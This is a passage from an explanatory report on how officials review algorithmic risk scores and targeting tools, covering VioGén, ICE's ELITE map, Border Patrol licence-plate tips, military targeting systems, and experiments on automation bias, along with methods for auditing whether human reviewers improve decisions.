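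The researchers developed methods to correct for this. Even then, the officers predicted poorly, and in some cases worse than chance. The errors were consistent with several known biases, including overreacting to some information and judging a case by its resemblance to a typical one.

The study undermines the assumption that more human discretion means better protection, because an officer's freedom to override a score does not help a victim if the officer's judgement is worse than chance. It does not show that software would do better, because it did not compare the officers with a tool like VioGén. The officers also had a poor questionnaire, so their results may understate what people can do with better support.

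Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has been in charge of VioGén since its early stages, defends the system on similar grounds. He told ABC News that the tool significantly reduces biases from professionals' subjectivity, and that officers with a lot of experience of it tend to trust it. If that trust is justified, an acceptance rate of 95% is good news, but independent evidence is scarce. Eticas points out that most studies of VioGén come from researchers who helped to develop it, and the Spanish Interior Ministry never accepted Eticas' offer of a free internal audit.

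On this evidence, VioGén's one-way override is easier to defend than a general ban on overrides. It prevents an officer with poor judgement from withdrawing protection, but still lets an officer act on alarming information that the form does not cover. It also means that some women get more protection than they need, which takes officers away from others.

A one-way override, like a threshold, reflects a judgement about which mistake is worse. If ICE had mainly wanted to avoid detaining harmless people, it could have let officers release someone against the tool's advice without an explanation, but required a good reason to detain. An agency more concerned about preventing crimes by people it had released would choose the opposite rule.

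An agency could also ask officials to explain why they accept a tool's output as well as why they reject it, as one PRECOBS department did, but this takes a lot of work. An official who has to justify hundreds of routine acceptances will probably start pasting in the same sentence, and the explanations then won't show much about how carefully anyone looked.

Grogger and his co-authors found that more skilled officers used information from outside the questionnaire to improve their predictions, while less skilled officers used such information in ways that made theirs worse. A duty to explain disagreements with the score deters officers in both groups who are busy or afraid of blame, and these may well include the officers whose corrections would have been most useful.

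To find out whose overrides help, an agency would have to compare them with what happened afterwards. ICE collected a typed reason for every disagreement, but according to Vice, the system lacked the follow-up data needed to judge its accuracy.

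## Targeting tools that agencies describe as information only

ELITE is a map that ICE officers use to find people to arrest. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) describes its output as address data. Unlike ICE's Risk Classification Assessment, which could recommend detention and recorded when an officer disagreed, ELITE makes no recommendation about detention or release for an officer to override. The US Border Patrol similarly passes tips about drivers to local police, who decide whether to stop the car. In both cases, officials decide whom to arrest or search, but software affects whom they encounter.

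### The ELITE map

ELITE has been in use since June 2025. In *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026), five ICE officials say that every deportation officer's phone now comes with it.

Each potential target appears on the map as a pin. The person's dossier includes their name, date of birth, photograph and immigration number, and their address has a confidence score from 0 to 100. The New Republic's *ICE Is Using a Terrifying Palantir App to Determine Where to Raid* lists some of the sources named in the user guide: the Department of Health and Human Services, the agency that processes immigration applications, and CLEAR, which may be a commercial investigation product. The digital rights group EFF says the health department's information includes data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

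The score estimates whether someone lives at an address, not whether that person is dangerous or in the country unlawfully. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* reports that officers use it to judge whether an address is worth visiting and to find areas where several promising targets live close together.

Officers can select people one at a time, or draw a shape on the map to select every potential target inside it. They can filter the results by criminal history, location and other criteria. They can also view a heat map and export a list of targets, according to a summary of the guide by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The guide indicates that officers may need to turn off the normal safeguards for "special operations" against "groups of pre-defined aliens". EFF quotes an instruction to disable filters in order to "display all targets within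 a Special Operations dataset".

404 Media reported in *ICE Agents Have List of 20 Million People on Their iPhones* that a senior ICE official at a border security conference described what amounts to such a list. The White House adviser Stephen Miller has said the administration's target is 3,000 arrests a day. At that rate, arresting everyone on the list would take more than 18 years. Officers therefore have to choose among far more people than they can arrest, and the map is one tool they use to choose.

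### Address data or a targeting tool

US federal agencies must take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Law enforcement tools are presumed to be high-impact, but an agency may determine that a particular tool is not. DHS made that determination for 46 of its 205 active AI uses, including ELITE, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

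In its inventory entry, the US Department of Homeland Security explains that ELITE's outputs are "limited to normalized address data", meaning addresses in a standard format. It adds that officers validate these outputs before acting, and that enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation that includes human analysis.

Palantir gives a similar account. It told EFF that ICE uses ELITE for "prioritized enforcement", to find likely addresses for specific people, such as those with a final removal order or serious criminal charges. It calls its own role "data integration". According to an internal Palantir text excerpted in 404 Media's *This Is Palantir’s Justification for Building ICE’s Master Database*, the company's first three weeks of work on the project focused on people who had already received a final removal order.

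The user guide calls ELITE "a targeting tool" for "identifying and prioritizing high-value targets". This seems to conflict with the department's account, possibly because the two describe different parts of the product. The DHS inventory lists uses of AI, and the only AI in this entry is the commercial language model that extracts the addresses. The entry does not mention the map, the drawing tool or the confidence score. Someone who examined only the language model could reasonably conclude that it has little influence on decisions.

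However, officers use the whole app, and an extracted address matters because it can become a pin on the map. Even the inventory entry goes beyond address data in places, describing the outputs as "enriched leads" that officers review and then share between offices to coordinate operations.

DHS has classed other ICE tools as high-impact. They include Mobile Fortify, an app that compares the face or fingerprints of a person in front of an officer with government records, and the Hurricane Score, which rated from one to five how likely a person was to abscond while their immigration case was pending. Both tools' results concern a person, whereas ELITE's score concerns an address. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that ICE had retired the Hurricane Score by July 2026 and mentions no change to ELITE's status in that month's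 update.

### The arrests in Woodburn, Oregon

On 30 October 2025, ICE officers without a warrant arrested a woman, identified in court papers as M-J-M-A-, in Woodburn, Oregon. She went to court the same day, and Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ordered the officers involved to testify in person, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

A deportation officer identified as JB testified that ELITE was "kind of like Google Maps" and that ICE used it to see how dense an area was with potential targets. JB said officers would go to a denser area rather than a house with a single pin and perhaps a 10% chance that the person lived there. 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE* quotes from the transcript.

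JB's sworn testimony describes normal practice, so it is better evidence of how officers use the map than the inventory entry or the user guide, which describes only what the app permits. But JB is one officer, and teams in other regions may work differently.

According to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*, the judge wrote in the opinion of 27 February 2026 that the pins marked people with an "immigration nexus". This could mean little more than earlier contact with the immigration authorities, and could even apply to people who had immigrated lawfully and become US citizens. Testimony also described the leads as, "generally speaking", "not accurate".

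The operation went roughly as follows:

1. Officers went to an apartment complex after receiving "intelligence" from ICE's Portland field office.
2. They read out licence plates at random to a colleague, who searched a database for the owners. One officer called the site "target rich" in a group chat, because several vehicles there had owners with a criminal or immigration nexus.
3. They saw a man get into a white van, ran the plate and concluded that the registered owner was on a target list. They followed the van without confirming who was driving.
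4. During the arrests, an officer photographed M-J-M-A- and searched for her face in Mobile Fortify. The app returned a "similar person", and a second search returned somebody else.

An officer could have stopped at any of these steps, so none was automated in the strict sense. But nothing in Biometric Update's account suggests that the officers had gone there to find M-J-M-A-, and the one tool they used to identify her left them unsure who she was. ICE took her to a detention centre in another state the same day and released her within days.

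The headlines overstate the evidence that ELITE selected this particular complex. The field office's "intelligence" may have come from the map or from somewhere else, and "target rich" referred to the plate checks. The judge concluded that officers targeted Woodburn and similar communities because many agricultural workers lived there, which officers could have known without an app. JB's testimony suggests that officers generally would have gone elsewhere if the pins had been elsewhere, but it is unclear whether this was true for Woodburn.

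The government's lawyers argued that a January 2026 memo had resolved the problem by telling agents to assess and document whether each person was likely to escape before agents could get a warrant. The judge doubted that agents were following the memo in practice. His injunction requires such an assessment before every warrantless immigration arrest in Oregon, along with regular reports on those arrests. It covers the decision to arrest and does not stop ICE from using ELITE to choose areas. The government appealed in April 2026.

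### How doubtful leads can select a neighbourhood

It can make sense for officers to rely on a map whose leads they consider inaccurate. Suppose that a confidence score of 10 means a 10% chance of finding the person at the address, and a score of 80 means an 80% chance. A team would find an average of 0.8 people at a house with one pin and a score of 80, but two people at an apartment complex with 20 pins and a score of 10 each.

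| | House | Apartment complex |
|---|---|---|
| Pins | 1 | 20 |
| Score for each pin | 80 | 10 |
| Expected number of targets living there | 0.8 | 2 |
| Chance that at least one lives there | 80% | 88% |

The last figure assumes that the scores are independent. The complex is the better choice for a team that wants to make arrests, even though each address there is probably wrong. One ICE agent in the Oregon case testified that there were verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day, and a single house is unlikely to yield that many.

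If 200 people live in the complex, 198 are not targets. Officers who wait outside and check cars will mostly meet these people, and may question or arrest some of them. The 20 weak leads together brought the officers there, but DHS could truthfully say that no address from ELITE was a principal basis for any of these arrests, because the people arrested never had a pin.

A tool that only selects where to look can therefore determine who is affected. This does not require automation bias, because officers can follow a lead without believing it. The Philadelphia patrol officers likewise drove to HunchLab's squares despite their doubts.

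Biometric Update suggests a legal reason why ICE may prefer areas to addresses. A probability score is poorly suited to getting a judge's warrant to enter a home, but officers can wait for people to come out onto pavements and into car parks, where constitutional protections are weaker. This is an inference from the tool's design and the law, and ICE has not confirmed it.

Better address data can also protect people, because an officer with the right address for someone with a removal order disturbs fewer neighbours than one with an old address or none. Palantir's description of ELITE fits this use, but the app supports both. Which use is more common depends on the orders, filters and arrest targets that ICE sets.

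### What ICE has not disclosed about ELITE

In September 2026, *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan) still found no public account of ELITE's precise data sources, accuracy, safeguards for human review, officer training, or actual role in stops and arrests. The contract under which ICE acquired it is also unclear.

It would help a great deal to know what share of arrested people had a pin before the operation began, and what share of leads officers dropped after checking them. If nearly everyone arrested had a pin, Palantir's description would be largely right. If many did not, the map would mainly be a way of choosing neighbourhoods.

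ICE may already have some of the data. Palantir told EFF that "indelible" audit logs track the use of its tools, so the logs might show which areas officers searched before an operation. EFF objects that logs protect people only if someone uses them to detect harm and make changes. The immigrant rights group Just Futures Law has sued ICE and DHS to obtain contracts, training materials and other records about Palantir's tools.

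The department argues that ELITE is low-risk because officers review its output. One officer told Loftus that ELITE is among the first applications new recruits get, and that they can open it before full background clearance. ICE had just added more than 12,000 employees while shortening its training. Background checks mainly concern whether someone will misuse the data, but shorter training can directly affect how well recruits spot bad leads.

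More careful review would solve only part of the problem. A supervisor who approved each lead could remove people whom ICE had no reason to arrest or whose address looked wrong, but could not review the neighbours, because they are not on the list.

### Border Patrol's tips about drivers

The Associated Press investigation *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) describes how the US Border Patrol uses a network of cameras to look for suspicious journeys. The cameras read licence plates and record each vehicle's location. An algorithm compares the vehicle's route with usual "patterns of life" and flags unusual routes for an agent to inspect. The agent may then ask local police to stop the vehicle.

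Drivers have attracted suspicion for using back roads, driving a rental car or making a short trip to the border region. Tau and Burke could not find out exactly how the algorithm defines an odd route or a quick return. For a time, the Border Patrol also had access to at least 1,600 cameras in 22 states through one private company, so the programme reached far beyond the border.

Border Patrol units also analyse financial activity, according to 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*. They pass the results to local police, who stop people not suspected of a specific crime.

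Local police need a legal ground to stop a car, and traffic law gives them many. Joel Babb, a sheriff's deputy in Texas, said under oath that "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for". In 2022, Babb stopped Alek Schott, who had driven from Houston to a town near the border, spent the night in a hotel and met a colleague for a business meeting. Border Patrol agents knew about the trip and asked for the stop. Deputies held Schott by the road for more than an hour, searched the car and found nothing. It is unclear from Tau and Burke's account whether the algorithm or an agent first picked out the car.

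A traffic violation explains very little about why police stop one driver and not another. Suppose 100 drivers break some minor rule in front of a deputy in an hour, and the deputy stops two of them. Each driver has a 2% chance of being stopped. If the Border Patrol asks the deputy to stop a particular car, that driver's chance rises to close to 100%, but the deputy can write down the same violation either way.

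### How a prediction disappears from the record

Agents and police call these "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stops, because they wall off the real reason for the stop from the official one. Babb testified to typically writing "subsequent to prior knowledge" in reports, which indicates a tip from another agency but gives little detail about it. An auditor reading such a report could not tell whether the knowledge came from an informant, an agent's hunch or an algorithm.

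The tips were often sent over WhatsApp. Babb deleted a group chat with federal agents, though Schott's lawyers recovered some of the messages. A participant in another set of chats switched on disappearing messages. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol tried to keep the programme out of court documents and police reports, and proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details about its hidden cameras.

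Police and court records sometimes contain evidence of the prediction behind a stop. In February 2025, police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped the delivery driver Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving 50 miles per hour in a 45 zone. Police and court records state that the Border Patrol had requested the stop. The officer found no contraband but arrested him over thousands of dollars in cash, which his employer said came from customers. Prosecutors brought no charges. In a California case, a Border Patrol agent acknowledged in a court document that a car was singled out because of an analysis of "suspicious travel patterns".

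These examples come from arrests, court cases and a lawsuit, which leave records. A driver whom police search and release is unlikely to learn about the tip, and defence lawyers and judges cannot question a prediction they do not know about. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how many such stops happen and how they usually end.

The missing records also make it hard to judge how reliable the flags are. One former agent claimed that the programme found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. A former official from another part of the Border Patrol knew of no successful stop that relied on licence-plate patterns alone. After finding nothing in Schott's car, Babb said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". The 85% figure may reflect the agent's skill in choosing among the flags, and Babb may have meant searches in general. Calculating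 a success rate would require a list of all the tips, including those that led to nothing.

US Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, says it uses the cameras to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks. It says a strict policy framework, federal law and the constitution govern their use, and that it cannot discuss details for national security reasons. A former official defended the practice by saying that agents have always developed hunches about smugglers' routes, found a legal basis such as speeding, and pulled drivers over for questioning. On this view, the software only makes an old practice more sophisticated.

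That description fits the stop, but an agent at the roadside can have hunches only about cars that pass by. The cameras let the agency compare the journeys of millions of drivers, most of whom no agent would have noticed. Secrecy about camera locations is easier to justify than secrecy about the tip. Smugglers could use a map of the cameras to avoid them, but they would learn much less from a police report stating that the Border Patrol had requested the stop because of a travel pattern.

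ICE has its own licence-plate tool, which DHS classed as high-impact. FedScoop found that the July 2026 inventory moved the tool back to a pilot without explanation and removed the information about its safeguards. The previous version had listed all of those safeguards as "in-progress".

### Military targeting

Armies select targets under greater time pressure. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), a +972 Magazine investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that software of that name had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The officers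 were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check how long reviews took.

The US military used Maven, a Palantir system, in the war on Iran that began in February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages about one every 86 seconds, but the average does not show how long anyone spent on a target, because many teams can work in parallel and prepare targets in advance.

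One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so Maven's role in choosing the target remained in dispute.

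## Testing whether the human reviewer makes a difference

Press reports on the Minab strike partly blame over-reliance on AI. To check such a claim, an investigator would need to know whether the software was wrong and what the people who approved the target would have decided without it. Investigators can rarely establish both in real cases, so researchers run experiments in which they make the software give wrong answers on some trials and count how often people follow it anyway.

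### The flight simulator experiment

Much of the research on automation bias builds on *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which compared errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. The volunteers were 80 students, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail.

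The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching several gauges and a map. Over eight trials, 100 events required them to press a button, for example when a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an on-screen aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid missed six events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

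The table shows the average number of events each group handled correctly, calculated from Skitka's figures. The group without the aid got no prompts.

| What the aid did | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| No prompt (6 events) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Wrong prompt (6 events) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

An omission error is missing an event because the aid did not flag it, and a commission error is following a wrong prompt despite contrary information. Students with the aid followed an average of almost four of the six wrong prompts, although the correct information was on the same screen.

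The students did this even though they underestimated the aid, which was 94% reliable both at announcing events and at giving correct instructions. On average, they put each figure at about 82%. People can therefore rely too much on software whose accuracy they underestimate, and telling them that it makes mistakes may not be enough.

In the 1999 study, students with the aid did better over the 100 events as a whole. According to the article's abstract, participants without the aid did better, which is true of the 12 events where the aid failed. Each correct prompt gave the students with the aid about 0.13 more correct responses, and each failure gave them about 0.52 fewer. If those rates stayed the same, the aid would do more harm than good once it failed in more than about 20% of events. A tool can cause new errors and still reduce the total, so automation bias is not in itself a reason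 to remove it.

### Advice that matches what people already believe

The flight experiment did not test whether people would have followed the same wrong instructions from a human. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch studies that compared responses to algorithmic and human advice. In one, 605 participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert.

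Another study, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern called selective adherence. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference.

When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, they found neither automation bias nor selective adherence, so the evidence for selective adherence in these studies does not come from officials. They suggest that the civil servants were unusually alert to discrimination because a scandal over childcare benefits had just exposed the harm done by a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch government.

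Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. Participants who saw a risk score made less accurate predictions than the score alone, and they could not reliably judge their own accuracy or the score's. Seeing the score also led them to raise their risk estimates for black defendants and lower them for white defendants.

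In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen describe an experiment with 124 Dutch police officers. The officers completed 294 scenarios in which suspects had fled after a robbery, burglary or stabbing, and a mock AI recommended one of two places to intercept them. After a cash machine robbery, for example, one place was near the motorway, which officers had said robbers almost always use, and the other was not.

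Officers rated their trust in the AI's advice from 1 to 7. When the AI gave no explanation, the average was 5.26 for advice that matched police experience and 4.73 for advice that did not. Adding an explanation made no significant difference. Each extra point of trust raised the odds that an officer would go to the recommended place by about 28%, though this was only just statistically significant.

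Selten and colleagues conclude that automation bias seems less of a risk in this kind of work than a preference for advice that confirms one's own view. Their experiment supports the claim about confirmation better than the claim about automation bias. Neither place was objectively correct, so the researchers could not count how often officers followed wrong advice. They also excluded officers who got no AI advice from the analysis, so the results do not show where officers would have gone without it.

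If the finding holds, officers will tend to catch the software's errors when these look wrong to them, but miss errors that fit their own prejudices. If developers remove a bias from the software, officers who hold that bias may trust it less.

### Aircraft identification by civilians and cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task. Participants looked at an aircraft for up to ten seconds and decided whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then usually got a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

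People with very little background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a bit more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI but not enough to see its limits. But these figures count all switches, including those that improved an answer after correct advice, so they measure general reliance on AI better than they measure automation bias.

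In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. When the AI was wrong and the picture showed enough to prove it, the estimated chance of switching to the wrong answer was 18% for the survey group and 8% for the cadets. The paper's headline figures of 9.0% and 3.9% are lower because they also include trials with correct advice.

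Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public and took the test three years later. They also got 77% of the practice questions right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. The difference between the groups remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores and knowledge of AI.

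People can also err by rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after dismissing their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. They report that both groups in the experiment rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials.

That 45% probably overstates the problem. According to the paper, the figure counts only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But the totals of 1,592 trials for the public and 516 for the cadets are close to the numbers expected for all the easier trials with AI advice (about 1,560 and 524). If the totals include trials in which the AI and the person agreed, many of the "rejections" came from people who were already right and had nothing to change.

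### Why the results differ and how far they apply to police work

The students in the flight simulator followed about 65% of wrong prompts, while the cadets rarely switched to a wrong answer. Several differences between the experiments could explain this:

- The students had to check a prompt while steering, whereas the cadets had only one thing to do at a time.
- The cadets had committed themselves to an answer before they saw any advice. The students got the prompt first.
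- The students' aid was usually right, so following it was a good habit. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.
- Cadets are training for a career in which such mistakes can kill people, although nothing serious depended on the test itself.

Expertise helps in some settings, because a reviewer who can do the task can compare their own judgement with the software's. But it does not reliably protect against the software's errors. Wrong advice from software also makes experienced radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms.

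Police work differs from all these experiments in ways that could shift the results in either direction. An analyst may see thousands of alerts over several years and learn the outcome of very few. People usually change their behaviour more after noticing a software failure than after a long run of correct advice, but they rarely recognise a mistaken burglary alert as a failure. Officers also face blame, which no participant did. Selten and colleagues add that officers often work in small teams and under pressure to decide quickly.

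The experiments show that people can follow wrong advice even with the correct information in front of them, and that their prior beliefs affect which advice they trust. The 8% and 65% rates come from cadets and students, so they can't be used to estimate how often border officers accept wrong hits.

### Attempts to improve review

Explanations have had disappointing results in policing experiments. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested text explanations, picture explanations and both together on retired police officers and lay people who used a predictive policing system. The combination increased the officers' trust but did not improve their decisions. No version led to appropriate reliance, which Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, describe as neither stubbornly rejecting nor complacently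 accepting advice.

In a later flight experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense, because a warning to double-check prompts is little use when there is no prompt. Two-person crews did no better than people working alone, so the police departments that had PRECOBS operators discuss each alert with a colleague may not have reduced errors by doing so.

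Making people answer for their decisions has a less certain effect. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some professional pilots in a simulator that they would be accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also falsely remembered seeing expected signals, so a reviewer's sincere account of a decision can be wrong.

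*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* reports a clearer improvement. In this 2022 experiment, people made their own prediction first, and the system showed its advice only when it predicted the advice would be useful. Their final predictions were more accurate than those of people who always got advice, and they were more attentive to the advice they received. The method requires a system that can predict when a person is likely to be wrong. It also gives the system's designers control over which judgements are challenged.

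Other researchers have tried to make the reviewer's job more bearable. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave participants 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred strategies such as focusing on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses.

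*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer study of eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their corrections changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to review made the work more interesting, and a feature for sharing cases gave them a sense of community. They were still unsure whether their work mattered, and police analysts who never learn what happened after an alert may have the same doubt. The study did not test whether the tutors caught more errors with these features.

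### Two analysts with the same acceptance rate

Suppose two analysts review the same 1,000 alerts, of which 200 are wrong. Analyst A rejects 60 wrong alerts and 140 right ones, while Analyst B rejects 180 wrong alerts and 20 right ones. The table compares them with a reviewer who accepts every alert.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 80% | 100% |
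| Wrong alerts rejected | 30% | 90% | 0% |
| Right alerts rejected | 17.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Correct decisions | 720 | 960 | 800 |

An auditor who looked only at acceptance rates could not tell reviewer A from reviewer B. Yet A makes fewer correct decisions than someone who approves every alert without reading it. A is only a little better than chance at finding wrong alerts, because rejecting 200 alerts at random would catch 40 wrong ones on average.

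Reviewer A prevents action on 60 wrong alerts but also drops 140 right ones, so A could still be worth employing if acting on a wrong alert is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as dropping a right one. Reviewer B is worth employing unless dropping a right alert is at least nine times as harmful as acting on a wrong one.

A useful summary is the percentage of wrong alerts an analyst rejects minus the percentage of right alerts they reject. The difference is 12.5 percentage points for A and 87.5 for B. It is zero for an analyst who accepts every alert, and zero on average for one who rejects alerts at random, because neither's decisions depend on whether the alert is right.

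An agency could estimate this gap without re-examining all 1,000 alerts by checking a random 100 that each analyst accepted and 100 that each rejected. For A, about 18 of the accepted alerts and 30 of the rejected ones would turn out to be wrong, compared with about three and 90 for B. The agency can then scale these figures up to the full numbers of accepted and rejected alerts. Checking only accepted alerts, as in the PRECOBS trial, would leave out half of the calculation.

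The hard part is finding out which alerts were wrong. A passport check can show whether a passenger is the wanted person, and a visit can often show whether somebody lives at an address. For a burglary forecast, the agency would have to ask other analysts to judge the case without telling them what the first analyst decided, and those analysts may make the same mistakes.

### Recording a judgement before showing the advice

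Re-examining cases shows whether the final decisions were good, but not how the software influenced them. To find that out, the agency can have analysts record their own judgement before they see the score, as in the aircraft experiments.

Suppose an analyst gets 70 of 100 cases right before seeing the tool's scores. After seeing them, the analyst corrects 15 mistakes but changes five right answers to wrong ones, ending with 80 right. By comparing the two sets of answers, the agency can see that the scores helped overall but misled the analyst in five cases. Without the first set, those five errors would look like the analyst's own.

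This method is limited when the software chooses the cases, because an analyst who opens an alert already knows that the software flagged it. The agency can reduce this problem by mixing in similar cases that the software did not flag. This also gives the agency a small sample of the cases that nobody would otherwise review.

The earlier judgement may not be independent either. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* found signs that people who repeatedly see an algorithm's advice begin to imitate it, including its weaknesses. If experienced analysts do this, the record will understate the software's influence.

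Judging each case twice takes longer, so an agency would probably do it only for a random sample. The method is unsuitable when an officer has only seconds to act. People may also defend their first answer once they have written it down, which would change the behaviour the test is supposed to measure.

### Randomly withholding the advice

An agency can also show analysts the software's score in a random half of cases and withhold it in the other half. Because the split is random, a difference in decisions between the two halves is probably due to the score. Analysts judge each case only once, so they have no earlier answer to defend.

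This shows what the software adds to human judgment. To find out whether the reviewer makes a difference, the agency also has to compare the final decisions with those the software would have made alone. It can work these out by applying the threshold to the original scores, without letting the software act alone. If analysts with the score do no better than the score alone, as in Green and Chen's experiment, the review is not improving accuracy, though it may have other purposes.

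Small agencies may have too few cases for such a test. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall in the acceptance rate from 80% to 70% takes about 290 cases in each group. The PRECOBS trial in Baden-Württemberg produced 308 alerts in 11 months, so collecting enough cases there would have taken nearly two years. Detecting an effect on rare events such as killings would take far longer.

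The main risk of withholding the advice is to the people it might have protected. An officer who does not see a high VioGén score may give a woman less protection than she needs. An agency could reduce this risk by revealing the score once the officer has recorded a decision but before it takes effect. This would make the test a version of the one above. The agency could also use closed cases, although officers may be more careful when they know they are taking part in a test.

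### Planting errors

Baum and Laux point out that a supervisor who watches a process and chooses not to intervene has no effect on that output, but may still be ready to stop a bad one. To distinguish a vigilant reviewer who has seen only correct alerts from one who is not reading them, an agency can plant alerts it knows to be wrong and count how many the reviewer rejects. Airport security services do something similar by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage.

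If one alert in 50 is a plant, an analyst who reviews 1,000 alerts sees 20 plants. At the rates in the example, A would catch six of them and B would catch 18. The 95% confidence intervals for their catch rates are wide, roughly 12% to 54% for A and 68% to 99% for B. Twenty plants are enough to distinguish a very good reviewer from a poor one, but too few to rank two good ones.

The results apply only to the kinds of error that the agency plants. A reviewer may spot an impossible date of birth every time and never notice that the software overstates the risk posed by people from one neighbourhood. The agency also has to plant some correct alerts, because a reviewer who rejected every alert would get a perfect score on a test that contained only errors.

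In live work, a planted alert could lead to a real stop or end up in another agency's database. To prevent this, the agency would have to use invented people and withdraw each alert before it leaves the reviewer's screen. But reviewers may easily recognise invented people, because they lack the untidy records of real ones. Testing for omission errors is riskier, because the agency must hide a real alert to see whether anyone notices the danger without it. The agency can avoid that risk by replaying old cases.

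### Time, information and the direction of overrides

Software logs can provide evidence that is easier to collect. They can record how long a reviewer spent on each case, which can show that a proper review was impossible, for instance if the file takes three minutes to read and the reviewer approved it after ten seconds. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) lists lack of time, context and skills among the reasons why people rubber-stamp a computer's suggestion.

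A long review is weak evidence of a good one. Some people who follow wrong advice never check the other information, but others check it and discount it, or look at it without taking it in. A file may also stay open while the reviewer answers the phone. An evaluator can learn more by checking whether a reviewer spends longer on difficult cases than on easy ones, and whether reviews get shorter when the queue grows. Collecting these times takes little effort, but if managers set a minimum review time, staff can meet it by leaving files open.

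An auditor should also find out what reviewers can see besides the score. If they have only the score and the data behind it, they can catch a calculation that looks odd but not a fact missing from the database. The PRECOBS operator who knew that a flat had stood empty could add information that the software lacked. Logs show which other records a reviewer opened, and the written reasons for overrides may show which facts mattered. Neither proves that the information improved the decision, and Mosier and colleagues' study of pilots suggests that people's memories of what they saw may be unreliable. Opening more files also reduces privacy, because reviewers learn more about people who may have done nothing wrong.

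Finally, the agency can count overrides of low and high risk ratings separately. ICE officers disputed far more low ratings than high ones, which a single override rate would have hidden. The agency can also compare override rates between groups of people to look for selective adherence. If officers accept 90% of high scores for one ethnic group and 70% for another, they may be trusting the software more when it matches a stereotype.

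The software may also be more accurate for one of the groups, in which case the officers are right to treat its scores differently. Telling these explanations apart again requires a sample of cases with known answers from each group. The agency would also have to record or estimate ethnicity, which creates a sensitive database that officers could misuse.

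## How the law decides whether a decision is automated

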